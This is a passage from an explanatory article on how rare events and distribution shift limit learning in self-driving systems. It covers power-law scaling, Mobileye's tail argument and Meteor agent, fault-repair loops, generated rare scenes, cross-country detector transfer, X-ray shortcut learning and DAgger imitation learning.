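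With these frequencies, error follows a power law, and a rough argument shows why. After *n* examples, the system has probably met most cases more common than one in *n*, and few of the rarer ones. The case with a share of 1/*n* has a rank of about $n^{1/\beta}$. All the cases beyond rank *k* together have a share proportional to $k^{-(\beta-1)}$, so the share the system has not met is

$$\text{error}(n)\;\propto\;\left(n^{1/\beta}\right)^{-(\beta-1)}=n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$$

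For β = 1.25 the exponent is 0.2. Ten times the data then removes 37% of the error.

Hutter also tried the calculation on the first 20,469 words of a book, where more than half of the distinct words appeared only once. Over the first 1,000 examples, error followed a power law fairly well, with an exponent of about 0.25. After that it fell faster than the power law, because the file contained a limited number of words. The number of rare driving situations may also be limited, but nobody knows how many there are.

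Hutter's result for a system that only memorises may also hold for neural networks, even though they don't need to see every model of van to recognise a van. In *How rare events shape the learning curves of hierarchical data*, Kang, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained deep networks on artificial data built from rules that combine with one another, as grammar combines words. When some rules were much rarer than others, following Zipf's law, the exponent had the same form as Hutter's.

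*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calls power laws in the data a popular explanation for power laws in learning. In the rival theories described earlier, the exponent depends on other properties of text or on the network itself.

### When common cases have several right answers

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argue that driving is harder than this. A driver behind a slow lorry may reasonably overtake or wait, but the recording shows only what the driver did. In the paper's model, 90% of the examples show one common scene with two equally good answers, and each is labelled with one of the two at random. The other 10% are rare cases whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, and each case has a single right answer.

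Every example of the common scene pushes the network's internal numbers towards whichever answer the label happens to give. These pushes cancel out on average, but their sum drifts at random, and some of the drift disturbs the numbers that the network needs for rare cases. After *T* examples, the useful pushes for rare case *i* add up to about $p_iT$, while the disturbance is about $\sqrt{T/d}$, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. The network learns the case once the useful part is the larger:

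$$p_iT\gtrsim\sqrt{T/d}\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p_i^2}$$

If a case makes up one in a million examples and *d* = 1,000, Hutter's system needs about a million examples, enough to include the case once. Mobileye's network needs about a billion, which would include it 1,000 times. Across the whole tail, the larger data requirement halves the exponent to (β−1)/(2β).

| β | Exponent when one sighting is enough | Data to halve error | Exponent with ambiguous common cases | Data to halve error |
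|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 0.25 | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 32 times | 0.1 | 1,000 times |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2,000 times | 0.045 | 4 million times |

The halving depends on common and rare cases sharing the same parameters. Hutter also analysed random label errors and found that they left the exponent for Zipf data unchanged. His system stores each case separately, so label errors in one case don't affect another. Real networks share parameters between cases, but only experiments can show how much training on common scenes interferes with learning rare ones, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua report none. Their formula also implies that this interference makes no difference for cases more common than one in *d*, which the network can learn from a single example.

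They point out that β = 1.25 gives an exponent of 0.1, close to values measured in practice. The match is weak evidence because they did not measure β for driving, and other values would have given other exponents.

The argument also fits planning better than perception. Two good drivers may choose different gaps in traffic, but they should usually agree on whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, because that question usually has one right answer. The nearest equivalent in perception is a wrong or inconsistent label, such as automatic labelling can produce.

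### Does safe driving need 10⁴⁰ times the data?

A companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), estimates that reducing loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ would take about 10⁴⁰ times as many parameters and as much data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a reduction of this size as the kind of leap that safe driving requires. The arithmetic is correct, since with an exponent of 0.1, a 10,000-fold reduction takes $10{,}000^{1/0.1}=10^{40}$ times the data.

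The exponent is more doubtful. Both posts attribute values below 0.1 to the Chinchilla law for language models, but the Chinchilla study itself, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), gives 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart, found that the fitting program had stopped too early, and corrected the exponents to 0.35 and 0.37. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to results from another text dataset, requiring the two exponents to be equal, and got 0.35.

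The earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues, whose formula has a different form, gives values below 0.1 for data (0.095), parameters (0.076) and computing power (0.050). Mobileye appears to have misattributed Kaplan's values to Chinchilla.

The choice of exponent greatly affects the estimate when extrapolating this far. The table includes two driving exponents from the previous section, one of them calculated from Waymo's published detection scores.

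| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Data needed to cut error 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, language | 0.095 | 10⁴² times |
| Mobileye's assumption | 0.1 | 10⁴⁰ times |
| Waymo's pedestrian detector | 0.11 | 10³⁶ times |
| Zheng and colleagues, driving paths | 0.188 | 10²¹ times |
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.28 | 10¹⁴ times |
| Chinchilla, as corrected | 0.37 | 10¹¹ times |

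These rows are not forecasts. The Chinchilla formula has an irreducible loss of 1.69, so a language model's total loss can't approach 10⁻⁶ however much text it is trained on. Loss on text also doesn't measure how often a car fails to detect a person.

Extrapolating the curve that far is also a problem. Kaplan and colleagues varied the amount of text about a thousandfold, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and used it to predict larger ones. In tests with a gap in computing power of around 50-fold, the predictions got worse as the gap widened.

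The exponents for driving are closer to Mobileye's 0.1 than to Chinchilla's, and its conclusion holds even in the table's most optimistic row, which requires 10¹¹ times as much data. Tesla's fleet, at its estimated 500 years of driving a day, would take about 28 million years to record 10¹¹ times the 447,000 hours behind Waymo's 84 models. Mobileye's figure of 10⁴⁰ is not a credible estimate, and the company has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells a competing approach. But if driving error does follow a power law with an exponent in this range, randomly collected driving will not reduce it 10,000-fold.

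### Repairing one fault at a time

Companies with fleets look for failures and repair them rather than collecting data at random. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and the University of Ottawa, calculates how long this takes using a version of the coupon collector's problem. Someone who buys packets of picture cards at random completes most of a set quickly, then buys many packets of duplicates before finding the last card.

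A system starts with *M* faults, each belonging to a different scenario. In every round of the loop, one of the *M* scenarios comes up at random. If its fault is still there, the system fails, and engineers repair the fault with probability *q*. When *r* faults remain, a round leads to a repair with probability *qr*/*M*, so the next repair takes *M*/(*qr*) rounds on average. Adding these up gives the total:

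$$\text{rounds}=\frac{M}{q}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1M\right)$$

With 1,000 faults and a 50% chance of repair, the average waits are:

| Stage | Rounds |
|---|---|
| First repair | 2 |
| First 500 repairs | 1,400 |
| Last ten repairs | 5,900 |
| Last repair alone | 2,000 |
| All 1,000 repairs | 15,000 |

The later repairs take longer in this model because the system fails less often, not because they are harder to make. At the halfway point, every second round produces a failure to study, but with one fault left, only one round in 1,000 does. Any loop that learns from failures has this problem. If a fleet's cars fail once every 1,000 miles, a million miles of driving produces 1,000 failures. If engineers improve the cars to one failure every 100,000 miles, the same distance produces ten. The fleet then has to drive 100 times as far to supply as many failures, and a larger share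 of the data its triggers upload will be false alarms.

Chang and colleagues recommend using each failure to repair a whole group of related faults, including ones no one has seen yet. Suppose the 1,000 faults fall into 100 groups of ten, and an attempt to repair a whole group works only 10% of the time. Applying the same formula to the 100 groups gives about 5,200 rounds, roughly a third as many as repairing faults one at a time. Repairing groups would be faster at any success rate above about 3.5%.

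Repairing faults in groups would have less effect on the backlog of faults that engineers know about but have failed to repair. With these numbers, the backlog peaks at about 250 when engineers repair faults one at a time and about 230 when they repair them in groups. Chang and colleagues show a much bigger difference, but they assume a 33% success rate and groups of up to 100.

In this simplified model, the faults are finite in number and equally likely to come up, each belongs to exactly one group, the groups are the same size, and no repair creates a new fault or undoes an old one. Equal likelihood is an optimistic assumption. If the 1,000 faults instead followed a Zipf distribution with β = 1.25, repairing the rarest one alone would take about 44,000 rounds on average, nearly three times as long as repairing all of them in the original example.

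The advantage of group repair also depends on knowing which faults belong together. Chang and colleagues suggest working this out from written requirements, such as a driver's handbook, and mapping each failure to the conditions it involves, such as yielding to emergency vehicles or driving in poor visibility. They have not built such a system, and they list how to do so as a set of open problems. If the groups turn out to contain one fault each, the advantage disappears. (A later section looks at their main example, a fix for parked fire trucks that did not carry over to school buses.)

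### Estimating what no one has seen

Engineers can't count the cases their cars have never met, but they can estimate how often the next case will be one of them. The usual method is Good–Turing estimation, named after the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician Alan Turing. If $N_1$ is the number of kinds of case that appear exactly once in *n* observations, then

$$P(\text{next case is of a new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

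Suppose engineers sort 100,000 driving clips into categories by what is unusual in them, and 300 of the categories contain only one clip. The chance that the next clip will need a new category is then about 1 in 333.

Cases that have appeared once carry this information because they only just made it into the data. A kind with share $p_i$ appears exactly once in *n* observations with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

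$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

This is Hutter's formula for the error after *n* − 1 examples. The number of kinds seen once therefore estimates the error of a system that memorises, without anyone knowing the individual shares. (Hutter notes that his model is equivalent to one that Anne Chao used in 1981 to estimate the chance of discovering a new species.)

A company could also use the method to measure how heavy its own tail is. If the estimate falls from 3% after 1,000 clips to 1.9% after 10,000, the exponent is about 0.2, which corresponds to a β of 1.25. That measurement would be a better basis for Mobileye's argument than a β chosen to match language models.

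The estimate depends on how engineers define a kind. If they file every truck under "truck", a truck covered in trees no longer counts as new, and the estimate falls although the road is no safer. Observations also have to be independent, because fifty clips of the same overturned truck would make it look like a common event. The method can't count errors that left no trace in the logs, and it applies only to the roads and seasons that the sample came from. It also doesn't measure danger, since it counts a new kind of billboard the same as a new kind of obstacle.

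### Rare cases in real datasets

Hutter's system can learn a case from one example, but large image models need far more. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues studied 34 models trained on captioned pictures from the web, using five standard training datasets. They compared how often each concept appeared in the training data with how well the models handled it.

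Performance rose by about the same amount each time a concept became ten times as common in the training data. If 100 examples gave 40% accuracy and 1,000 gave 50%, for instance, reaching 60% would take 10,000. Models did clearly worse on concepts that never appeared in training. The trend held when the researchers controlled for how closely the training pictures matched the test pictures, which might otherwise have explained it, and it held again on artificial data. They then built a test set of rare concepts, called Let it Wag!, and all the models did badly on it.

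These were general image models, so the numbers don't transfer to a car's detector. But the pattern suggests that logging a rare failure once, labelling it and adding it to the training data will do little to fix it. The loop needs many varied examples of the same failure, and the rarer the case, the longer they take to collect.

Researchers have assembled driving datasets to make up for this. CODA collects unusual objects on real roads to test object detectors, and Waymo has released a set of recordings of rare, challenging situations. But even a dataset of rare cases is a small sample of the tail. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's set with a selection of rare cases from NVIDIA's by counting examples of two situations at complicated junctions. NVIDIA's selection had 671 examples of cones or closures overriding the lane markings, while Waymo's set had 52.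 NVIDIA's had 62 examples of a police officer or road worker directing traffic by hand and Waymo's had none, so a car could do well on every recording in Waymo's set without ever having to obey a police officer's signal.

### Mobileye's Meteor

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's answer to the long tail is to separate finding failures from fixing them. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and a rare case barely affects an average. If a system always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist, but such a scene makes up one in ten million examples, correcting the failure improves the average by at most 0.00001 percentage points. Mobileye instead proposes to minimise the error on the worst *scenario*:

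$$\min_\theta\;\max_{s}\;\text{average error of model }\theta\text{ on variations of scenario }s$$

Averaging within each scenario reduces the effect of wrong labels, because a wrong label affects one example while a real weakness shows up across many variations of the same scene. An older method called boosting gives extra weight to individual examples that a model gets wrong, so a single mislabelled photograph can distort the training.

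Mobileye's in-house tool for finding such scenarios is Meteor, an AI agent built around a model that processes images and text. It has an index of millions of hours of driving, with a written description of each clip and scores for qualities such as rarity and visibility. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, it works like this:

1. Meteor examines a failure of the current driving model and proposes a cause. In one example, it suggests that the model overlooks people whose legs or head are hidden.
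2. It writes search queries that should find more such scenes, such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves matching clips and tests the driving model on them. If the model does much worse than usual, Meteor accepts the explanation.
4. It adds the clips to the training data. When real footage runs out, it generates video of the same scenario, including versions at night or in snow.

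Mobileye reports no measured gain for Meteor, so the case for it rests on its reasoning and on similar work, which is encouraging. Zheng and colleagues cut the error on lane changes by a third with targeted data, and Luo and colleagues got better results when they chose a model's next training scenes based on its latest failures.

Under Mobileye's formula, the data needed to learn a case falls with the square of its share, so Meteor could cut the requirement 10,000-fold by making a case 100 times more common in training. But Meteor starts from failures on examples that Mobileye has already recorded and labelled, so it can't shorten the wait for a car to meet a new kind of case. Hutter's exponent describes that wait. With β = 1.25, eliminating all the delay that ambiguity adds would raise the exponent from 0.1 to 0.2, which would reduce the 10⁴⁰ figure to a still unachievable 10²⁰.

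To do better, Meteor has to name scenarios broad enough to include cases that no car has met. Like Chang and colleagues' group repairs, this approach assumes that training on some cases in a group helps the model handle the others. To test that assumption, researchers would have to hold back whole kinds of rare case, train the model on similar ones, and check whether it handles those held back.

### Generated rare scenes

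Simulated footage can provide more examples of rare events. Two projects from July 2026 measured how much it helps.

*OpenLongTail* starts with real recordings of rare events from a single front camera, such as a dashcam. Driving models usually also need side views, so the software works out how the car moved and generates what the missing cameras would have recorded. Only part of the surroundings is therefore artificial. Liu and colleagues used such recordings to train Alpamayo R1, a driving model from NVIDIA, and tested it in a closed-loop simulator on unusual events involving complex junctions, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and roadworks.

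| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random ordinary drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Rare events with generated side views, plus Waymo's | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Ordinary driving alone raised the score from 0.534 to 0.716, which is 85% of the gain to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. The rare events added the other 0.032, so most of the improvement probably came from adapting the model to the task. The generated views worked nearly as well as real ones, which is useful for anyone with a large collection of dashcam videos.

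The collision rates are less informative than they look because they seem to come from few events. The paper reports 53 events, but 58.8% matches ten collisions in 17 events, 11.1% matches two in 18, and 5.6% matches one in 18. If those are the real totals, 11.1% and zero differ by only two collisions.

Adding Waymo's recordings improved the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and roadworks but lowered the score at complex junctions from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the scarcity of cones and hand signals in Waymo's set, so adding rare data can apparently do harm if it contains too few of the relevant cases.

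In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether generated scenes improve perception. They chose trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving had yielded fewer than five clips of such trucks. The researchers adapted a video generator to these clips, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary driving so that it could still generate other scenes. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of the trucks in different settings and added them to 50,000 real clips.

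A detector trained on the real clips alone found 1.0% of the tree-carrying trucks in the test. Adding the generated clips, which increased the number of training clips by only 1%, raised this to 69.7%. Few measured fixes for a perception fault are this large. The detector's score on ordinary objects barely changed, going from 66.7 to 66.8.

It is also a single case. The test contained 99 labelled boxes, but real examples were so scarce that these may show only a handful of trucks, possibly the same ones the generator learned from. Cheng and colleagues report how many trucks the detector found but not how often it now mistakes a roadside tree for a truck, which could make a car brake for no reason. They could generate more examples from the few they had only after a car had encountered these trucks and someone had noticed that the detector missed them.

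## What happens when the road differs from the training data?

A detector trained on German cars can do badly on American ones, even though ordinary cars are common everywhere. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a system's training data and those that occur in use. This is a different problem from objects that are rare everywhere, such as trucks carrying trees.

### Kinds of shift

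For a perception system, each case consists of an input, such as a camera image, and a right answer, such as "cyclist". Researchers classify shifts by what changes:

- *Changed inputs* (covariate shift). The images look different, but the right answer for any given image stays the same. A pedestrian in fog may be only a grey smudge, but is still a pedestrian.
- *Changed frequencies* (label shift). Each kind of object looks the same as before but turns up more or less often. Copenhagen has far more cyclists than Phoenix.
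- *Changed meaning* (concept shift). The same input now has a different right answer. Most of the United States lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign allows it. In perception, one company's labels may count a person on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, while another's count the same person as a cyclist.

When an image is unclear, a detector relies on how often objects appeared in its training data. Suppose a certain blurred shape is ten times as likely to appear when a cyclist is present as when none is. The chance that the shape is a cyclist is about 9% in a city where cyclists are present 1% of the time, and about 53% in a city where they are present 10% of the time. A detector trained in the first city would underestimate the chance of a cyclist in the second.

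Engineers can often correct for changed frequencies by finding out how common each kind of object is locally. If the inputs have changed, they usually need examples from the new conditions, such as the flooded roads covered in a later section. If the same input means something different in the new place, some of the old labels are wrong there, and more of the old data won't help. Moving to a new city can involve all three changes at once.

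### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Models can lose accuracy even when researchers try to match new test data to the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time, had paid workers check them under the original instructions, and kept 10,000. Every model they tested did worse on the new photographs.

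| Model | Top-1 error, original test | Top-1 error, new test | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 29% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 52% |
| PNASNet, the best on the original test | 17.1% | 27.8% | 63% |

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against one suspected cause, overuse of the old test. Researchers had tuned their models against the same photographs for years, so the models might have adapted to those particular pictures. In that case, the newest models' gains should have partly disappeared on the new test.

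Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. A small difference in how people selected photographs had therefore reduced accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years.

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the shift much larger. Workers photographed everyday objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

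Part of that drop came from clutter in the photographs. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the labelled object in 18,574 of them and gave the models only the contents of the box. This raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimates that even a 30-point improvement in the original study's results would have left a gap of at least 15 points.

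The pattern that Recht and colleagues found also appears in other kinds of image. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on shifts that included newer satellite images and wildlife cameras in new places. When plotted on suitably rescaled axes, accuracy on the new data against accuracy on the old data was usually close to a straight line. Training a model on more data of the same kind improved its accuracy on both, but its accuracy on the new data was no higher than the line predicted. For a fleet that drives in one city, this suggests that more local recordings would also improve accuracy elsewhere, but a gap would remain.

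Miller and colleagues found an exception to this pattern when they trained models to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a new hospital. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so testing only on the original hospitals' slides could not have shown which models would do well.

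### Why CLIP did better

CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million captioned pictures, was among the first to score clearly above the line. Its accuracy fell by about 6 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, while most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12. Researchers call this advantage effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy the line predicts from its old score. By Recht and colleagues' formula, a model with 75% on the old test should get about 63% on the new one. If it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

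CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which might have explained its greater robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. They then trained one model on the images with their captions, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with ordinary labels. The captions made no real difference to robustness.

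Next, the researchers kept CLIP's kind of data and removed most of the language. They trained a model on 15 million varied web pictures without giving it any text, and used the captions only to search for category names. It performed about as well as a model trained the way CLIP was. The number of pictures could not explain the advantage either, because in earlier experiments, training on random subsets had changed accuracy but not effective robustness. That left the variety of the pictures as the main cause. Captions help indirectly, since they let developers use varied pictures that nobody has sorted into categories.

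Later work shows that variety helps partly by putting images like the test cases into the training set. CLIP does well on drawings, but its training data contain many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed them, leaving about 57 million natural photographs. Models trained on these did clearly worse on drawings and other artistic renditions than models trained on unfiltered samples of the same size, at every size tested. However, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on several styles of picture also helped with a style that the researchers had wholly or partly held back from the training data.

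Protection against one kind of shift may not carry over to another. Some developers have hardened CLIP against images subtly altered to fool it. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested these hardened versions on natural variation and found that they did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

### From Germany to the United States

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how well a car's detector works when it is trained in one country and tested in another. They used five public driving datasets. The German one, KITTI, was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, in clear weather and daylight. The other four come from American cities, and one of them also includes data from Singapore.

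The table shows how detectors that draw 3D boxes from lidar readings performed on nearby cars in plain view in Waymo's American recordings. A car counted as detected only if the predicted box overlapped the correct one by at least 70%. The results in the middle column are based on overlap as seen from above, and those in the last column also take height into account.

| Detector | Score from above | Score in 3D |
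|---|---|---|
| Trained in Germany | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| Same, with the average size difference added to each box | 86.1 | 16.2 |
| Same, after more training on German cars resized to American averages | 84.6 | 53.3 |
| Same, after training on ten labelled American scenes | 87.4 | 70.9 |
| Trained on Waymo's data | 90.1 | 85.3 |

The main problem was the size of the cars. The best-selling vehicle in Germany was a compact about four metres long, while in the United States it was a pickup truck about five metres long. Lidar measures a car from only one side, so the detector has to estimate the rest, and it had been trained on German cars. When Wang and colleagues corrected the size of each detected car's box without changing its position or direction, the 3D score rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

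On German roads, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the local one once the required overlap between predicted and true boxes fell below 40%, so they had mostly found the cars. This is reassuring, but a box that ends a metre too early can still give a planner the wrong position for a truck's rear bumper. The main results cover only cars, so they don't show that pedestrians would be as easy to detect in a new country.

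Ten labelled scenes recovered 80% of the lost 3D score on Waymo's recordings. Resizing the cars in the German data recovered 56% without any American labels, because it requires only average car sizes, which can be taken from sales figures. Detectors trained on two of the American datasets needed only 20 German scenes to match a detector trained from scratch on 500.

Local data helped less when the sensor was also worse. The nuScenes dataset, collected in Boston and Singapore, uses a 32-beam lidar, compared with KITTI's 64-beam lidar, and the ten scenes recovered only about a third of the loss there. A good sensor can also partly make up for unfamiliar surroundings. Detectors trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 in bird's-eye view on the nuScenes test and 78.8 on Waymo's, where each car reflects about ten times as many laser points.

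### New cities and bad weather

The usual nuScenes test doesn't measure how well a model performs in a city it hasn't trained on, because its training and test sets both include scenes from Boston and Singapore. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a stricter version that trains models on Singapore and tests detection, segmentation and planning on Boston.

Similar scenes can also mean different things in Boston and Singapore. Traffic drives on the left in Singapore, so a junction that looks like one in Boston may call for a different path.

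Training methods can make such moves easier. *RoCA* (2025) added a module during training that more than halved one Boston-trained model's collision rate in Singapore, before the model had trained on any local data. For another model on the same move, the module reduced the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.54 to 0.49 metres and the collision rate from 0.114% to 0.096%. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted driving models from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh by rewarding good driving, without recordings of local drivers. The adapted models did much better than the originals in both cities.

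Darkness and bad weather change the data from each sensor differently. Cameras work less well at night because they depend on outside light, while lidar supplies its own. Fog, rain and snow scatter lidar's laser pulses, so fewer return from distant objects and some bounce back from the droplets or flakes. The training data may contain few examples of these conditions. Of the five datasets that Wang and colleagues used, only nuScenes and Waymo's include rain, and KITTI and one other have no night driving.

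Much of the experimental evidence uses artificial weather. Miller and colleagues tested 790 image classifiers on small photographs with added fog and found that accuracy in fog tracked accuracy on clear pictures almost exactly. This pattern did not hold for pictures with added random noise, so accuracy on clear pictures is a poor predictor of accuracy on some kinds of degraded image.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to let a driving model adapt during the drive, without labels. Their method adjusts about 0.1% of the model's parameters using two signals. It makes perception more confident, and it compares the position the model predicted a moment ago with the car's current position. It keeps an adjustment only if the adjusted model would have predicted the current position better.

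Under severe artificial fog, brightness changes and noise, this on average recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions. It recovered 9% of the loss on a broader driving score.

Both signals have weaknesses for safety. If fog has lowered the model's estimated probability of a pedestrian to 30%, the quickest way to make the model more confident is to lower that probability to zero. Comparing the model's planned positions with the car's actual ones gave the model some information about what a good driver did, because a human was driving in the nuScenes recordings. If the model were driving, the car would mostly follow the model's plan, and the comparison would probably provide less information.

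### Chest X-rays from another hospital

Medicine provides a clear example of changed frequencies. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained models on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

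A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first figure was misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a rule that ranked X-rays only by institution would have reached 0.861. A model trained to recognise the institution was right more than 99.9% of the time, and some of the clues were as simple as the markers for the left and right sides.

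Tested within one institution, where this shortcut is useless, the same model had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Its performance in Indiana was therefore about what it had achieved all along. (Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

Zech and colleagues confirmed the explanation by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on test data from the institutions it was trained on. When they differed tenfold, its score rose on that test data but not in Indiana. A driving fleet could have the same problem if nearly all its recordings of snowploughs came from one city, because a detector could learn to recognise the city.

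Performance can also fall within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that identifies COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer.

Differences in labelling can add to the drop in performance. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* repeated an experiment on X-rays from a second Chinese hospital, and one model's average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.19. The second hospital classified each case using tests for the germ, X-rays and clinical diagnosis, so its labels may have meant something different.

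### The shift a model causes itself

A driving model can also create its own distribution shift. In closed-loop tests, small steering errors build up and take the car to positions that are missing from recordings of good driving. The model is more likely to make another mistake in those positions.

Suppose a model that imitates a human makes a wrong decision with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations like those in the recordings. In the worst case, one mistake takes it into unfamiliar territory and every later decision is wrong too. A mistake on the first of *T* steps then spoils *T* decisions, a mistake on the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. When ε is small, the expected total is roughly

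$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(T+(T-1)+\dots+1\bigr)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the length of the drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general result, which two of them had proved earlier. If each step costs between 0 and 1, imitation can add up to $T^2\varepsilon$ to the expert's total cost.

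They also prove a better limit for a model whose error is ε in the situations that it reaches by its own driving. The added cost is then at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

where *u* is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Take a model that makes ten decisions a second, with an error probability of one in a million. Over one minute, the limit for plain imitation is 0.36, and over ten minutes it is 36. With *u* = 5, the other limit rises only from 0.003 to 0.03. The advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. On a mountain road without a barrier, one bad decision could affect the whole rest of the drive, and *u* could be as large as *T*.

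To get such a model, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. An expert drives, and a model trains on the recordings.
2. The model drives, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it reaches.
3. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new model.
4. They repeat the last two steps, then keep the version that does best in testing.

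DAgger is a data feedback loop in which the model's mistakes determine which examples the expert labels. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. Training on more laps driven by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't include recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

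In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A model that imitated it got stuck against obstacles, in positions where the expert had never been. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and the model learned to get free.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for deployment feedback, but Foster, Block and Misra (2024) seriously challenge it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they show that plain imitation can also avoid quadratic growth when the training loss penalises the model for giving the expert's action low probability. They assume that the same model handles every step, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the model is capable of copying the expert exactly. Under these conditions, letting the model gather its own examples brings no general improvement.

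Real driving is unlikely to meet these conditions. Human drivers vary, and Foster and colleagues find that this can make quadratic growth unavoidable without further assumptions, even if the model gathers its own examples. A model that can't detect a pedestrian also can't copy a driver's response to one. The kart experiment used a very simple model that calculated steering directly from the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image, so it probably couldn't copy the human exactly. Foster and colleagues expect interactive training to help in practice, but say that current theory is too coarse to explain when.

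Newer driving models still have trouble recovering. *AUTOAGENTO* (2026) cites a simulator test called Fail2Drive, in which seven models did 16.3% worse on average when routes contained unfamiliar events. SimLingo, one of the models it lists, succeeded on 79.3% of ordinary routes and 55.0% of unfamiliar ones. *AUTOAGENTO* leaves the driving model unchanged and adds a separate detector, a set of rules that can reject a dangerous path, and a planner that tries other manoeuvres, such as reversing. Most of its gains came from avoiding collisions, though in some of those cases the car stopped and couldn't find a safe way to continue.

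### Gathering mistakes safely

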